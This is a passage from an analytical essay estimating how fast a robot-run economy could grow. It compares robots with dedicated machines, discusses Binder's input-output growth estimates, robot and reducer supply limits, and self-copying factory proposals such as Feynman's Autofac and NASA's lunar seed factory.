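When the lead time is short compared with the doubling time, the growth rate stays close to a. For example, a six-week lead time lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.73. Reducing capital per unit of output is then the best way to grow faster. If a is 0.8 and the lead time is three months, doubling a raises the growth rate by 76%, while halving the lead time raises it by only 8%.

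Growth depends much less on *a* when the lead time is long. Rearranging the equation gives *g* = ln(*a*/*g*) / τ, in which *a* appears only inside a logarithm. With a one-year lead time, a tenfold increase in *a*, from 0.8 to 8, raises growth only 3.3-fold. When *a* is 8, halving the lead time would raise growth by 50%, compared with 28% for doubling *a*.

Long lead times also reduce the proportional slowdown from inefficient robots. With no delay, replacing 10% of capital with robots at a ratio of 10 multiplies the doubling time by 1.9. If all capital has a one-year lead time, the same replacement raises the doubling time from 17 months to 27, a factor of 1.6.

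### Starting with a small industrial base

These calculations assume that dedicated machines have enough work. A small industrial base would leave many of them mostly idle, and it might not be able to afford them, since a base worth $10 million can't buy a $63 million press line.

Suppose dedicated machines would make up 30% of the capital in a large, efficient base, and robots doing the same jobs would have an average capital ratio of 3. In a small base that ran the dedicated machines at 5% load, those machines would need 20 times as much capital per unit of output as fully loaded ones. The base's doubling time would be nearly six years, compared with 17 months if it used robots.

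As the base grows, its best mix of equipment changes. Each operation should switch to a dedicated machine when demand reaches the break-even load, provided the robots can move to other work. At a capital ratio of 10, the break-even load is 10% of the machine's capacity. If the base then doubles every 10.4 months, the machine will be full in just under three years.

Growth speeds up with these switches. In the example, the doubling time falls from 17 months to 13.5 once half the dedicated machines (by value) are in place, and to 10.4 once all of them are. If the first three doublings take 17 months each and the next three take 13.5, the base needs about seven and a half years to grow 64-fold. A base that could use fully loaded machines from the start would need a little over five years.

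Some switches from robots to dedicated machines would come late. For a set of 13 car panels, a press line needed less capital than robots once output exceeded about 10,500 cars a year. A base that makes 100 vehicles a year would have to grow about 100-fold before buying such a line, which would take nearly six years even if it doubled every 10.4 months.

A base can shorten this early period by buying smaller machines, such as a two-module placement machine or a single hydraulic press. It can also buy parts from factories that already have enough orders to keep large machines busy. A new robot-run factory in an industrial region could buy parts this way from its first day, so the problem is most serious for an isolated base that has to make nearly everything itself.

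### How quickly robots could be supplied

Robots have a lead-time advantage only if manufacturers can deliver them quickly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. Humanoid production was doubling every six months, but from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. Arm production was doubling about every eight years.

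Matching one press line took 2,000 robot cells with a total of 4,000 arms, so a year's world production of robot arms would match only about 140 press lines.

Making many more robots requires new factories. Denain and Rivière find that a factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or 6 to 9 at best, and at least two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the West takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, manufacturers would need about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

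Having to build a new factory first can eliminate the robots' advantage in delivery time. Suppose a dedicated machine takes 12 months to arrive and a robot from an existing factory takes one. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, the robots are the better choice up to a capital ratio of 2.1. If a new robot factory must be built first, which takes nine months, the limit falls to 1.14. If the factory takes two years, the robots arrive after the machine and are the better choice only at a ratio below 0.42.

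The supply of parts also limits how many robots can be built. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, so most robot joints need a reducer, a precision gearbox that trades speed for force. The humanoid in Epoch AI's estimate uses six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if no other industry used any of them, either supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the 2025 level. More complex robots would lower the limit. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that widespread use of such hands could multiply the number of reducers per robot by three or more.

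Reducer production can grow because it needs micrometer tolerances but no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and think a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times. They consider a scenario in which demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible. The lower range implies that production doubles every 9 to 12 months, and the higher range every 6 to 8.

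Robot production could therefore grow about as fast as the example economy, or faster, but it would start from a very low level. Ten million humanoids a year at $30,000 each would be worth $300 billion, and a tenth of US business capital is worth $3.6 trillion, so replacing that tenth would take 12 years of production even at a capital ratio of 1. While robots are this scarce, most would be more useful loading and maintaining dedicated machines than replacing them.

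These forecasts assume that human engineers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, though they expect these robots to speed up production after the first few waves. Robots could assemble reducers and help build factories, but the first wave would still have to come from existing factories and reducer suppliers.

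## Growth estimates for a fully automated economy

Several published estimates put the doubling time of a fully automated economy at about a year. In these estimates, robots replace workers but not dedicated machines, so it does not matter that a robot arm is far slower than a press or a can filler. The results depend on how much capital each industry needs and how many workers one robot can replace.

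### Two quick estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two simple estimates in May 2025. One compares the capital that manufacturers own with their yearly value added, which is their sales minus what they buy from other industries. If robots did all the work and manufacturers spent all their value added on new capital, the capital would double in about a year. The table for this calculation shows the doubling-time ratio upside down and uses billions instead of trillions, but neither error changes the result.

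The other estimate, based on how long a humanoid takes to earn back its price, also gives about a year. At the $100,000 price that Davidson and Hadshar assume, a robot has to do $100,000 worth of work to pay for itself in a year. If a worker costs $30 an hour, that is 64 hours of human work a week. A robot working at 30% of human speed, like some of those in factory trials, would need 214 hours a week, but a week has only 168.

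Both estimates leave out much of the supply chain. Manufacturers need ore, electricity and roads. Power companies need far more capital for each dollar of sales than most factories do. A robot's payback time leaves out even the factory it works in. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30 of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. But the economy couldn't double in six weeks, because the new robots would soon have no machines to work with.

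### From purchase records to a growth rate

Damon Binder's calculation covers the whole supply chain by using input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

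The calculation needs three tables, each with a row for every kind of good and a column for every industry:

- A lists the goods that an industry uses up to make a dollar of output, such as the steel in a car.
- B lists the capital that it needs for a dollar of yearly output, such as presses and buildings.
- D lists the goods that it needs each year to replace worn-out capital.

If x is the list of every industry's output and the whole economy grows at the rate g, then

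x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Output goes into making other goods (Ax), replacing worn-out capital (Dx) and adding new capital (gBx). Nothing is left for people to consume, so g is the maximum growth rate.

An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. Each dollar of materials uses up $0.20 of materials and requires $2 of machines. Each dollar of machines uses up $0.40 of materials and requires $1 of machines. Nothing wears out. If M is the output of materials and N the output of machines, then

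M = 0.2M + 0.4N

N = g(2M + N)

The first equation gives M = 0.5N. Substituting that into the second gives N = 2gN, so g is 0.5 a year and the economy doubles every 17 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, g falls to 0.4. If the machine makers switch to robots and need $3 of capital for each dollar of output instead of $1, g falls to 0.25 even without wear.

The full calculation works the same way with 398 industries. The growth rate g is an eigenvalue, meaning that some mix of outputs x makes the two sides balance. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one such rate goes with a mix in which every industry has positive output. That rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

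According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, moving from the present US economy to the fastest-growing mix raises machinery from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Robot manufacturing makes up 1.4% of the new mix, so this economy makes about 12 times as much machinery as robots by value.

### Robots as replacement workers

Binder adds two industries to the government's 398, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centers. Every industry keeps its existing machines and buys robots and computing in place of its workers. A car factory, for example, still has press lines, and robots load and maintain them.

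In the central case, a $30,000 robot body works nearly all 168 hours of the week, so it replaces about four workers who each cost $70,000 a year. That is $7,500 of robot per worker replaced, or roughly 10 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly wages.

The robot's computing happens in a data center. An eight-chip server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and Binder assumes that it can do the thinking of 130 workers. That adds 5 cents of capital per dollar of wages. This figure is much less certain than the robot's price because it depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

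The next table gives the growth rates for two levels of use, the first with realistic stops for maintenance and the second with none.

| Included in the calculation | Day and night, with stops | All 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel extraction need twice the capital | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment, 6 months for structures | 0.59 | 0.95 |
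| About half of output goes to consumption | 0.32 | 0.57 |

A fully automated economy doubles every 9 to 14 months if it reinvests all its output, and every 15 to 26 months if people consume about half.

The third row is supposed to cover both poorer ores and a switch away from fossil fuels, but the page's own energy results suggest that it is too optimistic about the switch. If solar panels with four hours of batteries supplied all the power, at the costs expected for 2030, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 a year. With nuclear power, it would fall to 0.50. Both figures are well below the 0.70 in the table, and neither allows for delays. Four hours of batteries also wouldn't last through a night. In his later summary, Binder accepts that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

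A fully automated economy might have to replace oil as it grew. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building the capital for an economy four times today's size would largely exhaust the world's oil. Gas would run short at roughly eight to ten times today's size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would greatly damage the climate.

### Robots that cost ten times as much

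Binder also tests what happens if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing. With plants running day and night, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, and the doubling time rises from about 10 months to 18. Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't affect the growth rate significantly. A drop of about 40% seems significant, although it is small relative to a tenfold rise in costs.

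Real robots are closer to the expensive case than to the central one. With the 80% uptime assumed earlier, a $100,000 robot that runs day and night at 30% of human speed replaces about one worker, so its cost per worker replaced is about 13 times Binder's $7,500. At their average price and reported speeds, UBTech's humanoids cost 9 to 14 times Binder's figure.

The test gives growth rates for only a few robot costs, but the rates in between are easy to estimate. In Binder's results, the reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, rises almost linearly with the cost of robots and computing. It is about 1.18 years when labor is free and increases by about 0.1 years for each multiple of the central cost.

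| Robot | Capital per worker replaced | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000, replaces four workers (Binder) | $7,500 | 0.79 | 10–11 months |
| $30,000, 30% of human speed | $30,000 | 0.63 | 13 months |
| $100,000, 85% of human speed | $35,000 | 0.61 | 14 months |
| Ten times the central cost (Binder) | $75,000 | 0.46 | 18 months |
| $100,000, 30% of human speed | $99,000 | 0.40 | 21 months |

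The rates that aren't Binder's are rough estimates. They probably overstate the effect of an expensive robot body, because his test makes computing more expensive too. They are more accurate for a slow robot, because it may need its computer for longer to finish each job.

Even slow, expensive robots would only double the doubling time, because robots are such a small part of the capital. But the test assumes that a factory can always compensate for slow robots by adding more. At a welding station with room for only one loader, a slow robot holds up the whole station. Such idle time could reduce growth as much as higher robot prices. In Binder's figures, running equipment at present levels of use instead of around the clock cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.56, about the same as making robots and computing six times as expensive.

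### What the dollar figures capture

The tables record dollars, not parts per hour, so the speed of a press or a placement machine affects B indirectly, through the capital each industry uses per dollar of output. A carmaker whose presses were twice as fast for the same price could make the same number of cars with less capital. The tables therefore measure output per dollar of equipment, averaged over the machines each industry has.

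A price change does not affect g as long as everyone pays the same price for the same good. If materials in the two-industry example doubled in price, a dollar would buy half as much of them. Producing a dollar's worth of materials would then require only $1 of machines, and producing a dollar's worth of machines would use up $0.80 of materials. The equations become M = 0.2M + 0.8N and N = g(M + N), and g is still 0.5.

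Real industries sell many goods at different prices, and those prices include profits, which can distort growth estimates. Ireland is the clearest example. With free labor and current levels of use, *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a growth rate of 1.14 a year for Ireland and 0.54 for the US. Multinational companies inflate the Irish figure by reporting profits there that they earn elsewhere, which makes Ireland's capital look more productive than it is. Without Ireland and the UK, whose capital data look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 for Germany to 0.68 for France. German factories probably don't need 70% more capital than French ones to do the same work, so part of this gap likely comes from the statistics.

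The American data are also coarser than the count of 398 industries suggests. The government reports capital for only about 70 groups of industries, and every industry in a group gets the group's average. A chip factory and a plant that places components on circuit boards both belong to electronics, so the calculation gives them the same capital per dollar of output, though the chip factory needs far more. The tables are good evidence about the average capital in large parts of industry, but they can't show what would happen if one factory replaced its placement machines with robot arms.

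### Why older methods might grow faster

The calculation so far holds American production methods fixed as they were in 2017. In the third part of the series, Binder lets the methods change and finds that, with free labor, the US economy of 1947 had a maximum growth rate more than twice that of 2017.

For seventy years manufacturers have replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed for each unit of output. Binder compares a 1947 steel mill that employs fifty workers with a 2017 mill that employs five but needs much more machinery. The newer mill is the better choice when workers are expensive, but the older one may be better if a factory can build robot workers for $7,500 each.

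The older methods used machines too, so this doesn't mean that hand work beats dedicated machines. The 1947 mill had furnaces and rolling mills, but people did more of the work around them. Robots using those methods would mostly carry, load, adjust and assemble. An industry could therefore have fewer machines per unit of output and still stamp panels with presses.

### How far industry would shift towards labor

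Economists measure how easily producers can replace machines with workers by the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, each machine needs a fixed crew, and cheap labor changes nothing. If it is 1, producers always spend the same shares of their budget on labor and capital, so when labor becomes ten times cheaper, they use ten times as much of it for each dollar of capital. In general, if the cost of labor relative to capital changes by a factor w and the elasticity is e, capital per hour of labor changes by a factor of

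w^e

Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage. With an elasticity of 0.5, capital per hour of labor would fall to about 28% of its former level (0.08^0.5). In his full calculation, half of all industries cut their machinery and buildings per unit of output by more than 50%, and half of them more than double the capital that replaces labor.

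The size of this shift is uncertain, as Binder acknowledges. Economists estimate the elasticity from small differences in wages, and a 92% fall is far outside that range. A factory might buy a better conveyor if its wages rise 10%, but that is weak evidence of what it would do if labor became almost free.

The shift also depends on robots being as cheap as he assumes. If they cost four times as much per unit of work, labor costs 32% of the present wage, and capital per hour of labor falls only to 57% of its present level. If they cost ten times as much, capital per hour of labor falls only to 89%, and industry has little reason to change its methods.

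### Mixing methods from five years

A second approach avoids relying on the elasticity by using methods that factories have actually used. Binder takes American input-output tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 and uses a computer to choose the best year's method for each good. He treats each year as an island with its own industries. The islands can trade goods that have hardly changed, such as aluminum and electricity, but each must supply its own construction and business services. Only the 2017 island can make robots and computers.

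An industry that uses a 1972 method must also use everything that went with it. For example, a 1972 aluminum smelter needs 1972 construction and even 1972 law firms. This rule prevents the computer from combining the best features of each year into a factory that nobody has ever built.

Binder found 97 goods he could compare across at least some of the years, and he divides them into three groups by how much he trusts the comparison. The most reliable group uses physical amounts such as tons or kilowatt-hours. The second also uses physical units, but the products have changed somewhat. The third uses sales adjusted for inflation, mostly between 1987 and 2017.

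### Cheaper equipment that wears out sooner

Equipment could also be made less durable than it was in the past. If an economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life. By the time the machine wears out, it makes up almost none of the economy's capacity. A cheaper machine that lasted five years would be nearly as useful and would leave more money for other machines.

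Companies have good reason to pay for durability at today's interest rates of about 5%. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, the average machine is only 15 months old, so most of that durability is wasted. But engineers can't save much by making some equipment less durable, because foundations and power cables have to carry their load or current from the first day.

Binder considers a uniform 10% cut in capital conservative. For larger cuts, he uses limits that Claude, an AI model, estimated for each type of equipment based on its parts. No measurements support those limits. About half of the gain comes from lighter or cheaper buildings, not from machines.

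### An estimate of four to eight months

The calculation also includes two smaller changes. Factories without people don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. Better management could also bring average plants closer to the best ones. Plants at the 90th percentile of productivity make about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of that gap.

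The rates below assume that plants run day and night, with realistic downtime, and that construction is as fast as in the fastest projects so far.

| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without offices and other provision for people | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, cheaper equipment and more labor | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
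| Five years' methods, most reliable goods only, without provision for people | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Five years' methods, all 97 goods, with better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

The fourth row has the best evidence. It relies on goods that he can compare by weight or energy and on removing offices, and it still gives seven months. The shorter times require most of the less certain changes to work at once.

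Energy could cancel much of this gain. In its fourth part, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy production currently limits growth more than any other industry. Without construction delays, or offices and other provision for people, the economy could grow at 1.15 a year on its present energy supply, doubling in 7 months, but at only 0.48 on solar power, doubling in 17. The third part doesn't recalculate the effect of running out of fossil fuels, so the estimate of four to eight months describes an economy that still burns them or has much cheaper solar panels.

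### Whether a robot can match a worker of 1947

Older methods need more workers, so they depend more on cheap and capable robots. In an invented comparison based on Binder's two steel mills, both mills make the same amount of steel, but the modern one has $10 million of equipment and five workers, while the older one has $7 million of equipment and fifty workers. The table adds the cost of replacing the workers with robots.

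| Capital to replace one worker | Modern mill | Older mill |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | $10.0 million | $7.4 million |
| $30,000 | $10.2 million | $8.5 million |
| $75,000 | $10.4 million | $10.8 million |
| $100,000 | $10.5 million | $12.0 million |

The older mill needs less capital until replacing a worker costs about $67,000. At $30,000 a robot, it needs less capital even if the robots work at only 30% of human speed, but at $100,000 a robot and that speed, it needs more. A factory that copied 1947 methods with the slower robots of 2026 would probably need more capital than a modern one, but it could gain a great deal if robots became as cheap as carmakers hope.

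Skill is a difficulty as well as speed. Workers in 1947 set up machines by eye, noticed when a tool was wearing out and fixed jams without being asked. Robots in recent trials did best when they repeated one simple task. Binder assumes AI that can do everything a person can, so he would expect it to learn these skills. If it can't, modern methods have an advantage because labor-saving machinery has already removed many of these tasks.

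### The goods behind the result

When the computer selects among the five years, it takes heavy industrial goods mostly from the oldest tables, because their capital per unit of output has risen the most since then. These goods are also the easiest to compare across years, since a ton of aluminum in 1947 was much like a ton now. But some of the extra capital may have gone toward cleaner air or safer plants, and an economy that returned to the old methods would lose those benefits.

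The machinery estimates come mostly from the 1987 table and are a weaker part of the result. Machinery makes up about a sixth of output in the fastest-growing version of the 2017 economy, so errors in these estimates have a large effect. Binder compares machines across years by their inflation-adjusted sales. If price statistics miss some of the improvement in quality, a 1987 machine tool will look as good as a 2017 one that cuts faster and more accurately.

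The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have. Over 70 years, a gap of that size compounds to about eightfold. The ideal factory for a robot economy might therefore combine modern machines with a crew as large as those common in 1947. Binder's method excludes that combination because it pairs each year's machines with that year's staffing, so it could also underestimate how fast the economy might grow.

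They also find that if producers had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would not have occurred. Their measure of productivity counts the labor that automation saved, and saved labor is worth much less when robots are cheap. So the finding explains why companies bought so much machinery, but it doesn't show that a robot-run economy should do the same rather than go back to older methods.

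For 1947, Binder had to use the mix of equipment and buildings from 1963, and he applied the spare capacity of 2017 factories to every year. If factories in the postwar boom were already busier than those of 2017, they had less room to raise output, and his estimate overstates how productive the old methods were. The capital figures also count old equipment at its depreciated value. American companies invested little during the Depression, so many machines still running in 1947 may have had almost no book value. Anyone building a new factory of the same design would have to buy all of those machines new.

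Even so, the direction of the result seems right. Companies that pay high wages have bought machines to save labor, and they would have bought fewer if labor had cost almost nothing. The size of the increase in growth is far less certain, and the results for all 97 goods deserve less weight than those for the most reliable group.

### Could chip factories hold everything back?

A reader of the first part objected that chip-making might be the main obstacle. Every robot needs computing, and advanced chips come from an extremely complex industry with long lead times. The reader doubted that manufacturers using present technology could double their capacity every year, even with enormous spending. Chips could well limit the fourth doubling even if they don't limit the first.

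Replying under the username djbinder, Binder separated two questions: how fast the economy can grow from the factories that exist now, and how fast it can grow once it has the best mix of factories. He argued that chip-making accounts for too little capital to hold back growth in the second case, even on pessimistic assumptions. If chip factories take longer to build, the economy can compensate by building more of them at once.

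The reply works for an economy already growing steadily. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, waiting two years for a factory multiplies its effective cost by five. This would raise total capital by only 4% if chip factories made up 1% of all capital, and by 20% if they made up 5%. The 20% increase is noticeable but far from decisive.

The argument is less convincing about the size of the chip industry. Binder wrote that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. That is quite possible, because the data assign chip factories the average capital of all electronics manufacturers. He also conceded that growth could be much slower if AI needed a thousand times more computing than he assumes, though he expects falling costs to solve that problem fairly soon.

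The reply doesn't settle the first question either. An economy can't double the number of chip factories under construction if it has too few of the machines that go into them. Older kinds of chips would be easier to make in large numbers and might be good enough for much of a robot's work, but probably not for all of its computing.

### The slower start

The second part of the series is about how long the present economy would take to reach its maximum growth rate. The US has plenty of shops, houses and hospitals, but machinery makes up only about 1% of its output, so it would have to build more factories that make machines before it could build much of anything else.

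Binder divides the economy into 71 industries and looks for the fastest path from their present sizes to the best mix, without letting consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start small. Electricity and other utilities would take the longest to double because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder uses them as the measure of overall growth.

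If plants ran day and night and new capital started work at once, utilities would double in 2.4 years. If half of output were reinvested and new capital took six months to start work, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% of output hardly helps at first, because the factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster.

Taking apart existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. The economy's surplus is mostly housing and offices, which are of little use for making machines, and people still need many of them.

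Robots would be scarce during these first years. In the model, their number grows from almost none at the start to more than 20 million around the fourth year. Slow robots would do the most harm in this period because machine tools would also be scarce, and every hour a machine tool sat idle for lack of a robot would delay the next factory.

People could fill many of the gaps. Binder expects that more people might work in factories during the boom. He also points out that growth wouldn't stop right away if there were a few tasks robots couldn't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. These workers could also load the most expensive machines by hand until robots were fast enough to take over.

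## Small systems designed to copy themselves

A whole economy starts slowly because it is large and has the wrong mix of industries for fast growth. A small system could avoid that problem by containing only the machines it needs to copy itself. Three proposals describe such systems in enough detail to show what share of the work would go to general-purpose robots and what share to special machines. All three exist only on paper or in simulations.

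### A machine shop in a shed

In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Feynman, 2024), the engineer Carl Feynman describes the Autofac, a metal shed about a meter on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains one robot, 30 centimeters tall, with two arms and a mobile base. Everything else is equipment for the robot to use:

- a computer-controlled mill and lathe, which cut metal into shape
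- a grinder, with an attachment for making ball bearings
- lathe attachments that wind motors and roll screw threads
- machines that draw wire and roll sheet metal
- a hardening oven, a hand press, a rotating table for cutting gears, and hand tools

The mill and lathe do most of the cutting, while the robot clamps parts, changes tools and assembles the results. A lathe falls between a general-purpose robot and a dedicated machine because it does one kind of operation but can make thousands of different parts. The bearing and motor attachments are closer to dedicated machines.

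The robot's share of the work is hard to automate. In a reply to Feynman, someone who had worked with robotic machining cells reports that the cells often ran for six hours or more without help. But people still had to change worn cutting tools once or twice a shift, then spend 30 to 60 minutes getting the dimensions right. Sometimes they had to clear tangled metal chips every 15 minutes. The company had been trying to fully automate production for more than a decade.

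Feynman estimates the Autofac's copying time from how long a machinist would take to copy a full-size shop. He takes the price of all the machines, subtracts the cost of the steel and treats the rest as wages. This gives about a year, an estimate that a professional machinist he consulted agreed with. He then adjusts for a robot that works around the clock, is half as fast as a person and uses equipment a fifth of the usual size.

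A commenter in another online discussion guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even excluding parts the shop couldn't make, such as electronics. The table applies the same adjustments to both estimates.

| Adjustment | Starting from one year | Starting from five years |
|---|---|---|
| Machinist in a full-size shop | 52 weeks | 260 weeks |
| Work around the clock (a quarter of the time) | 13 weeks | 65 weeks |
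| Robot half as fast as a person | 26 weeks | 130 weeks |
| Everything a fifth of the size | 5.2 weeks | 26 weeks |

If each copy took 5.2 weeks, one Autofac would become about 1,000 in a year. At 26 weeks, it would become four.

### What a screw machine would change

The commenter expected much of the five years to be spent on repetitive work such as making screws. Feynman's method probably undercounts this work, because the price of a machine tool reflects the factories that make its parts. Screws are cheap because dedicated machines make them by the thousand. A machinist making each one on a lathe would need far more time than an estimate based on its price would give. Feynman accepts that his estimate is too low if he has forgotten any machine that saves a lot of labor, so he included the thread roller and other special attachments.

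Suppose copying a shop takes 10,000 hours, or five working years, and making the screws takes 3,000 of those hours. A dedicated machine could make the same screws in 30 hours, but it takes 2,000 hours to build.

| Arrangement | Hours to copy one shop |
|---|---|
| No screw machine | 10,000 |
| Every shop has its own screw machine | 9,030 |
| Many shops share one | 7,030 |

A self-copying system has to copy its dedicated machines too. If the screw machine took more than 2,970 hours to build, giving one to every shop would slow growth. Sharing a machine works much better, because each new shop needs it for only 30 hours and one machine could serve more than 200 shops. But even a perfect screw machine can't save more than the 3,000 hours that screws take, so to save more time the shops would also need machines for other repetitive parts.

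Another reply to Feynman gives the example of motors, whose cores contain many thin steel plates that factories cut with dies. Milling them one at a time would take far too long. Feynman answers that the Autofac can roll its own sheet steel. It would still have to cut out the plates. A punch and die in the hand press could do this, but the Autofac would then have another tool to copy.

### Making everything smaller

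Feynman's largest gain comes from making parts smaller. If a part is a fifth as long and the cutting tool moves at the same speed, each pass takes a fifth of the time. The cuts are also a fifth as deep, so the number of passes stays the same.

A full-size shop weighs 6,250 kilograms, as much as 125 Autofacs. Together, those Autofacs would produce five times the weight of parts in the same time. If equipment cost the same per kilogram at any size, they would need 80% less capital per kilogram of output. The parts would be small, but once there were enough Autofacs, they could build larger versions of themselves.

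Small equipment probably costs more per kilogram. A small robot needs about as many cameras, motors and controllers as a large one, so 125 Autofacs need roughly 125 times as many as one full-size shop. Feynman would import all the electronics as part of a one-kilogram "starter pack" for each new Autofac. Steel and lubricant make up 98% of the material by weight, but one critic replies that weight is a poor measure because the other 2% takes much more effort to make. Feynman imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years, which would require a billion starter packs.

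The Autofac uses 3 kilowatts of electricity continuously. Wind turbines weigh very roughly 100 kilograms per kilowatt of capacity and produce about a third of their capacity on average, so powering one Autofac would take about 900 kilograms of turbine, or 18 times the Autofac's own weight. The Autofac would need nearly two years to make that much equipment at its normal rate of production. The real delay would be shorter, because towers take much less work per kilogram than lathes. But the five-week estimate assumes an outside power supply, which is one reason it is so much shorter than the economy-wide estimates of four months to a year.

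Some equipment can't shrink. Electric motors become larger relative to the machines they drive as those machines shrink, and a small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that a steel mill would have to melt at least a cubic meter at a time, enough to supply 15,000 Autofacs. Starting from one Autofac, a colony that doubled every 5.2 weeks would take more than 16 months to need a mill that large. Until then it would have to buy steel, just as a small industrial base would have to buy parts from factories with large presses.

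### NASA's lunar factory

The idea of a robot running an ordinary machine shop is much older than the Autofac. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, includes a note by W. E. Bradley about a shop that copies itself. Bradley suggests replacing the machinists with mobile manipulators called factons, which would operate the machines, carry parts between them and assemble new machines.

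The study also describes a much larger system, a 100-ton "seed" factory that would land on the Moon and grow using lunar soil and sunlight. The table gives its estimated mass in metric tons.

| Equipment | Mass |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Solar panels and their supports | 22 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Machines that make parts | 0.1–20 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 |
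| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Warehouse and transport vehicles | 2 |
| Other assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

The mobile assembly and repair robots are the most general-purpose equipment but make up only 4% of the mass of a 100-ton seed. Everything the designers call a robot makes up about a fifth, but some of these robots do a single job. The five paving robots, for example, only melt soil into slabs for the factory floor. The mining robots are more flexible, because one modified loader can dig, haul, fill, grade and tow. Most of the remaining mass is equipment that extracts materials, supplies power or makes parts.

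Freitas and Gilbreath report a replication time of one year, but the team chose that figure first and then estimated the equipment needed to achieve it. They describe the numbers as "only crude estimates". That is a year of working time, which their growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stop during the two-week lunar night. Setting up the seed takes another working year before replication starts, so the second factory would be ready four calendar years after landing.

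After that, the number of factories would double every two calendar years if each one built its own copy. If they all worked together on one copy at a time, each new factory could start helping sooner, and the doubling time would fall to about 17 months. After 20 calendar years, there would be 12,367 factories instead of 512.

Chemistry limits how small such a seed could be. The process for extracting elements from soil needs a plant that weighs about a ton, and the lunar design includes two slightly larger ones. A fully independent factory that used the full range of elements in American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kilograms of soil for each kilogram it built. The lunar design needs only 18 elements, which reduces this to 45 kilograms. Supplying the first 90% of a factory's materials takes 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram built, so Freitas and Gilbreath suggest that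 importing the last 5–10% may be cheaper.

*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (Metzger et al., 2016) proposes starting with a simpler set of machines that can't fully copy itself and making it more capable over time. The first excavators weigh 0.35 tons in total, compared with 4.4 tons for the mining robots of 1980. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) lists a 7.7-ton set of equipment, taken from the work of Metzger and colleagues, in which assembly robots make up about 6% of the mass.

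### Four robots on an asteroid

Jensen's own design starts with an 8.6-ton payload that includes four general-purpose robots, which together weigh 340 kilograms, or 4% of the total. Another 3 tons are control units and solar cells for up to 3,000 more robots, whose frames the first robots would make from asteroid rock.

The robots also build what Jensen calls helpers, such as trucks, rock crushers and machines that assemble trusses. The helpers have no electronics and run on clockwork and simple heat engines. The robots load and adjust them. After 12 simulated years, about 3,000 robots and 23,500 helpers have built the framework of a space station almost 5 kilometers across.

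Jensen uses truss-making to show how many helpers the robots should build. In this simplified example, they first copy themselves, then build helpers, then make trusses. For N robots and H helpers, the three stages take this many hours:

robots: 120 × log₂ N

helpers: 10,550 × H / N

trusses: 7,100,000 / (1.7H + 0.0425N)

The number of robots doubles every 120 hours. One robot needs 10,550 hours to build a helper, but robots can share the work. The station needs 7.1 million cubic meters of trusses, and a helper makes 1.7 cubic meters an hour, 40 times as much as a robot. Each extra helper lengthens the second stage, building helpers, and shortens the third, making trusses.

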